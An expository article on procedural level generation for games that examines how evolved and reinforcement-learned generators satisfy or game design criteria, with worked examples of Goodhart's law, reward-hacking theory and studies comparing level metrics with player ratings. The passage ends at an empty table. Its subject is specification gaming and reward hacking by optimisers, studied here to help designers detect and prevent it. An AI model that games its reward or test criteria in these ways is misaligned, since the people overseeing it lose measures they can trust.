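# Design Criteria for Content Generators: When Evolved and Learned Systems Satisfy Them and When They Game Them

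## What content generators are asked to do

Procedural content generation uses algorithms to create game content, such as levels, weapons, quests, characters or sets of rules. *Elite*, a space-trading game from 1984, fit hundreds of star systems into a few tens of kilobytes by storing each planet as a few numbers and expanding them into names, populations and prices on demand. Saving memory is one motive for generating content. The survey *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) adds reducing the cost of paying artists and programmers, making games that never run out of content, and overcoming the limits of human imagination. Commercial games use the technique widely. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) names *Diablo 4* and *Starfield* among the recent big-budget games that rely on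 it for their levels.

A generator is a program that produces many pieces of content. A level is one playable space of a game, usually stored as a grid of tiles such as wall, floor, door, and enemy. Constructive generators build a level once, using steps that cannot produce a broken one. Others produce a candidate, test it, and discard it if it fails. The test expresses what the designer wants in formal terms, and any such condition or score is a design criterion. How strict a criterion must be depends on the content. *Borderlands*, a shooter with randomly generated weapons, can include many useless guns, as Togelius and colleagues point out, because the player can drop one and pick up another. A dungeon with no way through, however, prevents the player from continuing.

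### Four ways of making a level

Search-based generation searches the space of possible levels for high-scoring ones, usually with an evolutionary algorithm. Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025) describe a small example in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*. The level is a maze on a 14-by-14 grid, and each of the 196 tiles is either solid or empty. A maze passes if all its empty tiles connect and the shortest route between the two farthest apart is at least 28 tiles long. The run starts with 100 random grids. A fitness function scores each one between 0 and 1 for how near it comes to passing. The algorithm then makes 100 mutated copies, changing about 5% of the tiles, or roughly ten per maze. It scores the copies, ranks them together with their parents, keeps the best 100 and repeats the process. Mutations that open a wall between two halves of a maze tend to survive, unlike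 those that block a corridor. The search stops after 200 rounds.

Reinforcement learning treats the same task like a game in which a learning program (the agent) edits a level and collects a score. In *PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020), each episode begins with a grid of random tiles. In the simplest version, the agent receives the grid and one randomly chosen location, and either changes that tile or leaves it alone. A hand-written reward function compares the level before and after. Removing a wall between two closed-off areas of a maze earns a positive reward because the maze then has fewer separate pieces, while shortening the longest path earns a negative one. The episode ends when all the empty tiles are connected and the longest path has grown by at least 20 tiles, or when the agent has made its maximum number of changes, equal to a fifth of the grid's tiles. Over 100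 million steps of training, the agent shifts towards edits that lead to more reward. The trained agent is then the generator. Training makes the method slow to set up, but the agent can then quickly turn a new random grid into a level because it needs no further search.

Both methods need someone to write the scoring function. Models trained on existing levels appear to avoid this. Summerville, Snodgrass and colleagues (2017), in *Procedural Content Generation via Machine Learning (PCGML)*, stress that designers can supply examples instead of codifying their design knowledge. They also warn that game content has to work as well as look right. Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators*, measured how large this problem can be for *Lode Runner*, a 1983 puzzle game about collecting gold. One generator they tested, Wave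 Function Collapse, cuts example levels into small patterns, records which patterns may sit side by side, and fills a new grid accordingly. Its levels looked good, but fewer than 2% passed a test of whether the player could reach all the gold. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 15%, but its levels looked messy.

Constraint solvers generate content from constraints, which are conditions that content must meet for the designer to accept it at all. In *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation*, Smith and Mateas (2011) have the designer declare what a level may and must not contain, and a general-purpose solver then finds grids that fit. A typical solver places a few walls of a maze at a time. If those walls seal off the start, it rules out every maze that contains them, without completing and testing each one.

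Language models have recently begun doing some of the designer's work. *PCGRLLM* (2025), named after *PCGRL*, uses them to write the reward function, and *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery* (2026) presents an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the generators. The designer's goal must still be expressed in a form that a computer can evaluate.

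### Three ways of scoring a level

Togelius and colleagues sort evaluation functions, their general term for fitness scores, by where the information comes from.

A direct evaluation function computes features of the content, such as the path length in the 14-by-14 maze or the firing rate of a weapon, and maps them to a number. The designer may base the mapping on intuition or a theory of what players enjoy, or fit it to data such as questionnaires. These functions are usually quick to compute, which matters when a search calls them thousands of times.

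Some content can't be judged well enough from features of the static grid. A simulation-based function has an artificial agent play the level and scores whether the agent won, how long it took, and how much its play varied. The agent may stay fixed or may learn as it plays. In one experiment that the survey describes, Togelius and Schmidhuber evolved rules for small arcade games and scored each set of rules by how well a learning algorithm learned to play by them, so impossible and trivial games both scored badly. Playability, meaning whether a player can complete a level, is most often tested by simulation, and in practice calling a level playable means that it passed some test.

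Interactive functions score content by how people respond to it during play. A designer can ask players for their opinion, which interrupts the game, or infer it from behaviour such as how long they keep using a weapon, which gives noisy data.

Withington and colleagues reviewed 86 recent papers that introduced level generators and found four ways of gathering data about the results. Three were almost exactly those of the 2011 scheme, and the fourth belongs to tools in which a person designs alongside the program. Researchers computed features directly in 37 cases and used human players in 27. These figures describe how people assess finished generators, not what the generators had been optimising.

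### What the designer wants and what the program measures

Togelius and colleagues call the design of an evaluation function ill-posed because the designer must first decide what to optimise and then how to formalise it. Both steps are difficult when the goal is "fun". The intended quality is what the designer wants from the content, whether or not anyone can compute it. A proxy is a computable measure used in its place. *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Earle, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rewards in this line of work as proxies for level quality. Khalifa and colleagues warn that solving a problem in their benchmark yields a generator that is good for "a specific hypothetical player", the one their evaluation functions describe.

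The *Lode Runner* test shows how wide the gap can be even for a property as simple as playability. Bhaumik and colleagues needed a quick check, so their simulated player cannot dig holes in the floor, though digging is central to the game. It also meets no moving enemies and may collect the gold in any order. The test passes 22.67% of the original, human-made levels. It is too strict about levels that require digging and too lenient about levels crowded with enemies. They note that a generator trained on it will learn to avoid layouts that require digging, and they rightly call the property "perceived playability".

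Asking people does not by itself close the gap. In the same study, 18 respondents compared pictures of levels and did not judge the reinforcement-learned ones more playable than those from Wave Function Collapse, even though no Wave Function Collapse level passed the check. The sample is small, and because nobody played the levels, the answers measure only how playable a level looks, which is another proxy.

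### Four outcomes

Suppose a designer wants small mazes in which the player has to choose between routes and can choose wrongly. The criterion is simpler and requires only that the shortest route from start (S) to exit (E) take at least 14 moves. In these three grids, `#` is a wall and `.` is floor.

```
Maze A      Maze B      Maze C

S..#...     S......     S......
##.#.#.     ######.     .......
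.....#.     .......     .......
.#####.     .######     .......
....##E     ......E     ......E
```

In Maze A, the generator meets the criterion by producing the kind of maze the designer wanted. The maze takes 14 moves to solve, and after the fourth the player reaches a fork where one branch is a dead end seven tiles long.

*The generator meets the criterion but not the intention behind it.* Maze B takes 22 moves, so a search that rewards longer routes would rank it above A, but it is a single corridor that gives the player no choices. This is gaming the criterion, also known as specification gaming or reward hacking. Neither term implies a motive. In *ASP with applications to mazes and levels*, Nelson and Smith give an example using a solver that returns only what its rules permit. In their ten-by-ten dungeon, the player must fetch a gem, carry it to an altar and leave by the far corner.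 Their style rules require walls on at least half the tiles, open space around the altar, and walls on at least three sides of the gem. The resulting maps obey every rule and look reasonable up close, but in many of them the player cannot get from the gem to the altar. Nelson and Smith left this flaw in deliberately as a teaching example, and they fix it by making the solver produce a valid solution along with each map.

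*The generator meets the criterion by repeating one solution.* In a thousand copies of maze A, each maze passes and would satisfy a designer who wanted a single maze. The problem is the lack of variety across the set, which a criterion that scores levels one at a time cannot detect. The longest possible path on a ten-by-ten maze is 54 tiles, and Khalifa and colleagues explain that an agent whose goal is exactly 54 will learn to make only the maps that reach it. That is fine for a designer who needs one level. To counter the repetition, they allow their agent only a small number of changes, so each result depends on the random grid it started from. The evolutionary runs described earlier had the same problem. When fitness was based on quality alone, all 100 final mazes passed in every run, but the benchmark's diversity measure counted few if any of them as unique.

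*The generator does not meet the criterion.* Maze C is an empty room that takes ten moves. In Khalifa and colleagues' tests on *Super Mario Bros.* levels, three search methods were run ten times each, and none produced a level that satisfied the quality constraints. Such levels may look absurd, but the generator has not gamed the criterion, and the remedy is a better search or an easier problem. Sometimes the test is at fault, as with the human-made *Lode Runner* levels that fail the check for reachable gold.

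Only the corridor in maze B and the sealed-off gem are gaming in the strict sense. The distinction matters in practice because fixing gaming requires a different criterion, but repetition can persist even when the criterion is good.

### Surprise and failure

Designers use generators partly to be surprised. Togelius and colleagues suggest that algorithms might produce rules, levels and stories for human designers to build on. This would be pointless if the results were always what the designer had in mind, so a level's odd appearance alone doesn't show that the generator has gamed its criteria.

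The best-known welcome surprise comes from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move on the fifth line that players are taught to make only on the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won, and its "Move 37" opened up new strategies for human players. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that the same optimisation process produces both such discoveries and the exploits that satisfy a task's wording but miss its point. If so, we can't tell a discovery from an exploit by how unexpected it is. The question was easy to answer in Go because the criterion, winning, was also what the programmers wanted, but level designers seldom have such a criterion.

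Smith and Mateas observe that designers may not know what counts as success until they have looked at many outputs, and they recommend revising the definition along the way. This is sound practice, but it makes it easy to excuse a failure by changing the goal afterwards. For example, a designer who sees maze B might decide that a long corridor would suit a chase scene. The level would then be useful, but it would still fail as a maze with choices. Sorting results into the four outcomes therefore requires an intention that the designer stated beforehand and, where possible, an independent check, meaning a test of the output that was not used to optimise the generator.

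That check also limits what different kinds of evidence can establish. Theory can identify conditions under which a score diverges from the quality it is meant to measure, but cannot show whether a given generator meets those conditions. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, has several formal versions. Comparisons of metrics with players' ratings show whether a proxy tracks opinion on the levels that people played, but reveal less about levels that a search has pushed to the proxy's extremes. Experiments can vary the criterion while holding everything else fixed, so they provide the best evidence on causes, but measurement is their weak point. Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, in *Evaluating content generators*, caution that measuring the property a system was built to produce can only confirm that the algorithm works. Case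 reports show that a failure can happen and often how. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 accounts, 16 of them new and first-hand, and mostly left out staged tests of misbehaviour, so most of the behaviour arose in ordinary research. But they chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often generators game their criteria.

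## Why optimising a measure can separate it from quality

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated about monetary policy in 1975, describes how a measure fails when it becomes a target, but doesn't explain why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), any of which can affect a level generator.

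### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a fitness function has a simulated player attempt each level three times and averages the results. The top-ranked level is probably good, but it probably also had three lucky attempts, because selecting for a high score selects for luck as well as quality. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can use Bayes' rule to discount the score.

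Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes levels into a region where the old relationship between the measure and quality no longer holds. The designer may have fitted too simple a formula, whose error was small on the original levels. Or something real may change past a certain point, as with Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge, which reads too low above the speeds it was built for. The same can happen with a simulated player limited to 1,000 moves. Suppose the criterion is the number of moves needed, and the program records 1,000 whenever the player never finishes. A higher number then means a more demanding level almost everywhere on the scale, but 1,000 means a broken one.

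In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with quality but does not cause it, so a generator can raise the measure without improving quality. For example, human designers who spend longer on a level may both balance it better and add more coins, so the number of coins would predict players' ratings. A generator that adds coins raises the count without improving the balance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned models that score text, gives a similar example with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

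Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. If a website pays the creators of its most-played levels, for example, some creators will work on titles and thumbnails instead of levels. An evolutionary search has no such goals, and whether a trained agent does depends on how loosely "goal" is defined. The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. That seems fair for level generators, since nearly everything a search does to a score already falls under the categories of noise, extremes or causes.

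### Picking the best of a thousand

The same essay suggests that the original law was probably not about the regressional effect, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a level's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator makes 1,000 levels and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6 on average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score, and the winner's expected quality is 2.3. A level picked at random has an expected quality of 0, and one picked by a perfect measure would have an expected quality of 3.24, so selecting by score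 still achieves about 70% of the possible gain. Halving every score corrects the designer's expectation from 4.6 to 2.3 but doesn't change which level wins.

Now give the error a heavier tail, so that extreme values are less rare. An error whose probability density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)² also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across all levels the score correlates with quality at 0.71, exactly as before. The winners are very different:

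| Error | Levels generated | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | about 8 | about 0.6 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | about 80 | about 0.06 |

A thousandfold larger search finds a better level when errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed it finds one that scores very high and is hardly better than a random pick. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by comparing how likely different combinations of quality and error are to produce a very high total. Normal distributions fall off so fast that the most likely combination is a good level with a favourable error. When the tails are heavy, one enormous error is more likely than large contributions from both quality and error.

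El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several such cases, also assuming that the error is independent of quality. They track the correlation between score and quality within the top-scoring fraction of candidates as that fraction shrinks. If quality and error are both normal, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If quality has an upper limit and the error is exponential, expected quality rises to a plateau, so further optimisation is useless but harmless. They call this weak Goodhart. If quality has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a distribution with a very heavy tail, expected quality rises and then falls back to the average across all candidates. During the fall, the correlation among the top candidates is negative, which they call strong Goodhart. The outcome reverses when quality has the heavier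 tail, because a very high score then usually comes from a very good candidate.

They derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case that is difficult for large searches to satisfy. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and quality, it may be counterproductive to select more narrowly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The maze search described earlier scored 20,000 new mazes for a final set of 100, and no criterion for fun will reach the correlation the rule would require there. However, the rule may not apply to that search, because it assumes a heavy tail.

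Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general versions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected quality returns to the plain average as the score required to keep a candidate rises without limit. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. According to a reply to a reader who questioned the word "catastrophic" in the earlier essay, the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill completely, and independent errors cannot make the outcome worse than average. For a level designer, this kind of failure would waste the search but would not by itself produce levels worse than random ones.

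### Whether a level generator fits the assumptions

Strictly speaking, no level generator has a heavy-tailed error, because a finite set of levels has a largest error. A 14-by-14 maze, for example, has 2¹⁹⁶ possible grids, about 10⁵⁹. Language models raise the same difficulty, so Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve describes it well. Many fitness functions also have a ceiling, like the benchmark's scores between 0 and 1. Once many levels reach the ceiling, further search cannot raise the score, and the quality of the output depends on what proportion of those levels are good.

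Optimising over a finite set can still select a bad output, even without a tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4, but it strongly triggers a spurious component of the reward. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. Over the generator's ordinary output, reward correlates with acceptability at about 0.88, yet the worst output has the highest reward. Similarly, if a bug inflated the score of one rare, poor level, a search thorough enough to find that level would select it.

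The model of optimisation is also too simple. The theorems describe drawing candidates from a fixed distribution and keeping those above a threshold. In an evolutionary search, the distribution changes every round, and the search reaches scores that random sampling would almost never produce.

Independence is the assumption that level generators most clearly break. It requires the score's errors to have the same distribution for good levels and bad ones. But if a test player can't dig, its errors on *Lode Runner* levels depend systematically on how much digging each level needs. Another reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* made this objection more generally, arguing that people usually worry about a proxy behaving differently in different domains, which is nothing like independent noise.

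Dropping the assumption doesn't always make things worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let quality and error be jointly normal with some covariance between them. Write a for the variance of quality, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. Among levels that score above a high threshold m, expected quality is then approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

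With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this gives one half, as in the calculation above. Quality keeps rising with the score even though the correlation among the top levels shrinks to zero, and they call this form benign. They assume that quality varies more than the error does, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that condition the fraction can be negative. For example, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give −0.25, so a higher score would mean a worse level. But such a score would correlate negatively with quality from the start, and a designer who checked it on a few dozen levels would reject it.

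In their second, more worrying case, quality follows an exponential distribution, the error has a power-law tail, and large errors go with low quality. Selection then drives expected quality towards zero, its minimum. Oddly, quality approaches zero faster when the error's tail is lighter. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where quality approaches its minimum, and in their summary they class the independent heavy-tailed cases as "weak". The 2024 paper used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top candidates, so the same case can have different labels in the two papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had also constructed a case in which quality falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality.

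Making a score more accurate can even make it less useful for selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a counterexample in which quality is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for levels of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, selecting for higher scores would keep yielding better levels. With the error removed from the best levels, the expected quality of the selected levels never exceeds 1, the top of the middling range, because only middling levels can have an error that raises their score, and at very high scores they outnumber the excellent ones. A criterion's accuracy on mediocre levels therefore matters as much as its accuracy on good ones.

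### A hundred enemies

An extremal failure can occur without random error. Suppose a player's enjoyment of a level with e enemies is 10e − 0.4e². (The figures are invented, though researchers have measured how enemy counts correlate with real ratings.) The designer has sixteen levels, one for each enemy count from 0 to 15. An empty level scores 0, enjoyment peaks at 62.4 with 12 or 13 enemies, and it falls to 60 at 15.

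Over these sixteen levels, the number of enemies, e, correlates with enjoyment at 0.93. The best-fitting straight line is 14 + 4e, so each extra enemy appears to add four points of enjoyment. With noisy ratings, the dip of 2.4 points at the end would be easy to miss. A generator set to maximise enemies, with room for 100 of them, places 100. The line predicts an enjoyment of 414 for that level, but the formula gives 1,000 − 4,000 = −3,000.

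Discounting for noise would not have helped, because the sixteen data points contain none. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and considers the extremal case harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation scales up. Capping the number of enemies at 15, the most anyone has tried, is an easy precaution in this example and holds the loss to 2.4 points. Such a constraint is harder to apply to a real level, which has hundreds of tiles and can have an unprecedented arrangement even when every count is within the usual range.

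### Hackable proxies

The results so far concern particular distributions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe whatever path the optimiser takes. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A proxy and a true reward function are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite order:

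J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two reward functions. Mazes A and B from earlier form such a pair. A generator that always makes B does better on route length, and one that always makes A does better by the designer's intention.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that every action probability can vary slightly in any direction. On such a set, two non-constant reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. A useful proxy therefore cannot ignore some of the designer's preferences between policies without reversing others. The theorem still applies to policies that nearly maximise the proxy, and to nearly deterministic ones, because those sets also contain open sets.

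A pass/fail test can rank a worse generator above a better one when generators choose levels at random. Suppose three levels have qualities 10, 4 and 0, and only the first passes. If each generator always makes the same level, the test never puts them in the wrong order, though it does not separate the second level from the third. But a generator that makes the best level 10% of the time and the worst level otherwise has a pass rate of 10% and an average quality of 1. The test ranks it above a generator that always makes the middle level, which has an average quality of 4 but never passes.

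Random mixing causes the problem, and Skalse and colleagues find that for finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic ones, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line when one plots how often each of them takes each action in each state. It also extends the definition to simulators that misrepresent how an environment responds, and finds that the same conditions on a finite set no longer guarantee a safe simulator. This matters to anyone who trains a test player in a simplified copy of a game.

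A level generator that edits tiles satisfies the theorem's assumptions about the environment and the agent, because the grid has finitely many states, the agent has finitely many edits, and it chooses among them at random during training. The theorem also requires that the designer's goal can be written as a reward for individual states and actions. The quality of a finished level can be written this way, but variety across a thousand levels cannot, so the theory does not cover repetition. A search that returns one level chooses from a finite set, so an unhackable criterion may exist, but the theory does not show the designer how to write one.

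The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely an optimiser is to find it, and hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares this definition with a looser one by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if maximising it leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets. With a cap of 15 enemies, the enemy count is hackable in the strict sense because it ranks 15 above 13, but not in the looser sense, because 15 enemies give an enjoyment of 60 and the sixteen original levels average 44. Without the cap, it is hackable by both definitions. The looser definition is probably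 closer to what a designer worries about.

### Why quality rises first and then falls

In a typical account of Goodhart's law, optimising a proxy improves performance on the true goal at first, then worsens it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for this decline. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. All possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and any reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Maximising a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction without leaving the shape.

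A two-dimensional example shows how optimising a proxy can first raise quality and then lower it. An agent has ten units of editing effort, of which it spends x on lengthening the main route and y on adding side branches. The proxy is 3x + y, but the designer cares more about branches, so true quality is x + 3y. Starting from nothing, the agent moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which is three parts length to one part branches. Both proxy and quality rise until the effort runs out at x = 7.5 and y = 2.5, where the proxy is 25 and quality is 15. The agent can then raise the proxy further only by shifting effort from branches to length. It ends at x = 10 and y = 0, where the proxy has risen to 30 and quality has dropped to 10.

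Quality falls along the wall if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the wall. In the example, these angles are 53 and 27 degrees, so quality falls. If true quality had been 3x + 2y, the first angle would have been only 15 degrees, and quality would have kept rising. A real problem has many walls, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the second angle shrinks with each one the agent meets, so the risk of a downturn grows as optimisation continues.

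The remedy they derive is to stop early. The designer states a bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each stage the algorithm measures how much proxy reward it gains per unit of distance travelled, and stops when that gain drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, a θ of 53 degrees gives a threshold of 2.5. The first leg gains 3.2 per unit and the slide along the wall gains 1.4, so the agent stops at the wall with a quality of 15.

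Stopping early can lose quality. Suppose the designer sets θ at 53 degrees to be safe, but true quality is 3x + 2y. The agent stops at a quality of 27.5 when it could have reached 30. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every downturn but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They recommend the rule where avoiding a downturn is essential. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a quite different model of very capable agents and reach the compatible conclusion that limiting an optimiser's capability by the right amount can make even a misspecified objective yield valuable outcomes.

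The guarantee holds only if θ is an upper bound. If the designer sets it too low, the result can be as bad as not stopping at all. The method also assumes that each step gains less per unit of distance than the last. An optimiser that doesn't follow this pattern may stop at a poor point but still avoids the downturn. For a level generator, θ is hard to determine. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, which for levels means having people rate many outputs, including strange ones. The coordinates are a practical problem too, since a grid with 10⁵⁹ states has at least that many, and a program can only estimate them from sample runs. The method doesn't apply directly to evolutionary search, which doesn't move a policy through this space, but a designer can still check quality during a run and keep earlier results.

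### How often real criteria fail

Karwowski and colleagues found a downturn in 19.3% of their experiments, but this figure is not the chance that a designer's criterion fails. Their environments were small and artificial, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells and randomly generated transition tables. They drew the true reward functions at random and made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random one. Designers instead look at some levels, notice flaws such as the corridors, and rewrite the fitness function, which should lower the rate. They also aim at qualities like fun, which no reward function in those experiments had to capture.

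The tail results leave the same question open. Researchers would have to measure the error of a particular path-length score to know whether it has a heavy tail, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical study of how common such tails are. Over-optimisation curves have been measured for learned judges of text, where a second, larger model can stand in for the true goal, but levels have no such stand-in. Marklund and colleagues remark that most reported reward hacking is benign and that changing the objective typically fixes it. This is reassuring about the severity of known cases but is little evidence about unnoticed ones. To estimate how often optimising a measure separates it from quality, someone would have to collect criteria that designers use, optimise generators hard against each one, and have people play the resulting levels.

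## Studies comparing level metrics with players' ratings

In several studies, researchers computed standard metrics on generated levels and had people play and rate the same levels. A metric here is any formula that turns a level into a number. The best-known metrics come from research with a different aim, to describe what a generator produces.

### Metrics for describing a generator

Papers on level generators used to show a few sample levels and report how fast the program ran. Smith and Whitehead (2010), in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, objected that a generator can make tens of thousands of levels in minutes and still be useless if many of them are effectively identical. They wanted to describe a generator's expressive range, the style and variety of the levels it can make. In expressive range analysis, the researcher generates a large sample, scores every level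 on metrics that describe the whole level, and plots the scores as a two-dimensional histogram with one metric on each axis. Peaks show what the generator makes most often, and holes show what it rarely or never makes. Changing a setting and plotting again shows how that setting affects the levels.

Their two metrics were linearity and leniency. Linearity takes the midpoint (xᵢ, yᵢ) of each of a level's n platforms, fits a straight line ŷ to these points, and averages their vertical distances from the line:

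(1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ)|

Three evenly spaced platforms at heights 2, 4 and 2 have a flat best-fitting line at 2.67, so their linearity score is 0.89. Platforms at heights 2, 4 and 6 form a regular staircase and score 0, the same as a flat floor. Leniency combines points for what a player meets: +1 for a gap, an enemy or a fall, +0.5 for a spring or a crushing hazard, −0.5 for a moving platform, and −1 for a jump with no gap under it. Confusingly, a high leniency score means an unforgiving level. Smith and Whitehead chose the points by intuition and hesitated to call the result difficulty, which they considered subjective and dependent on the order of the components.

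Launchpad's developers tried the method on their generator, which builds levels from rhythms of jumps and pauses. A plot of 10,000 levels was heavily skewed towards linear ones. They traced this to a small change made late in development: once Launchpad had used a component, it became slightly more likely to use it again, so upward jumps followed one another and formed staircases. They say they would never have noticed the skew without the plot. No position on such a plot is better than any other, since one designer may want straight levels for speed runs and another intricate ones to explore.

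Shaker, Nicolau and colleagues (2012), in *Evolving Levels for Super Mario Bros Using Grammatical Evolution*, carried the method over to *Infinite Mario Bros*, a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* that many researchers use. They reversed the sign of leniency, so that a high score means an easy level, and changed the weights:

power-ups − enemies − 0.5 × (gaps + cannons + flower tubes) − average gap width

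A level with two power-ups, three enemies and two gaps averaging three tiles wide gets 2 − 3 − 1 − 3 = −5. They also added density, the average number of hills stacked at each point along the level. With w for the level's width and h(x) for the number of hills in column x, density is

(1/w) × Σ h(x)

Their last metric, compression distance, measures how different two levels are. A program writes each level as a sequence of numbers that records, from left to right, changes in height, enemies, items and gaps. If C(s) is the length of sequence s after compression, and st is the two sequences joined end to end, the distance is

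(C(st) − min(C(s), C(t))) / max(C(s), C(t))

If each sequence compresses to 100 bytes and the joined pair to 110, the second level adds little new and the distance is 0.1. If the pair needs 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9. The average distance over many pairs measures how varied a generator's levels are, but it does not measure how good any of them is.

Researchers usually rescale these scores from 0 to 1 across the levels in one study, so a leniency of 0.5 means different things in different papers. Scores can be misleading even within a study. One of Shaker and colleagues' example levels contains four enemies but has the maximum leniency of 1, because 85% of its boxes hide power-ups. They warn that covering a wider range of the metrics does not necessarily mean better content.

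### How often researchers consult players

Researchers soon began using the metrics to evaluate generators as well. *A Comparative Evaluation of Procedural Level Generators in the Mario AI Framework* (Horn, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2014) compared seven generators and the original Mario levels on six of these metrics and offered the result as a benchmark. *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels* (Mariño, Reis and Lelis, 2015) listed a series of Mario generators that their designers had evaluated only with such metrics. *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (Hervé and Salge, 2021) notes that several metrics have become associated with claims about quality over time, and that many of these claims rest on common-sense assumptions.

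*Word2Minecraft* (2025), for example, uses language models to generate game levels. It calculates the "map enjoyment" of a valid map from the share of tiles that the player cannot walk on, on the assumption that obstacles force players to plan their movements. It then uses this measure to compare language models with an evolutionary algorithm. The paper concedes that the measure can fail in extreme cases. Maze B, the single corridor from earlier, is close to such a case because nearly half of its tiles are wall, and an even thinner corridor would score higher.

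In the survey by Withington and colleagues, 27 papers, just under a third of the total, used human players, though the count includes papers regardless of how well they did so. Only eight papers used a questionnaire validated by earlier research, and more than twice as many used their own questions. Thirty-three reported some fitness score for their levels, which Withington and colleagues consider a partial measure of quality at best and an actively misleading one at worst. More than half of the papers, 47, used a game or level format created for the study, so players' ratings of different generators can rarely be compared.

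### Four Mario generators

Mariño and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic comparison of these metrics with players' opinions. Thirty-seven volunteers recruited online completed the experiment. Each played a practice level and then one new level from each of four generators, in a balanced order, which gave 148 rated levels. After each level, players rated how much they agreed that it was enjoyable, looked good and was difficult, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Lower numbers mean the level was more enjoyable, better looking or harder.

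The Notch generator, which comes with *Infinite Mario Bros*, adds enemies and obstacles according to a difficulty setting. Two others join short Notch levels that people had already rated for difficulty. One arranges them so that the difficulty rises to a peak and then falls, and the other varies the difficulty at random. The fourth, ORE, builds levels with a quite different structure.

| Generator | Leniency | Linearity | Density | Compression distance | Enjoyment (low is better) | Difficulty (low is harder) |
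|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
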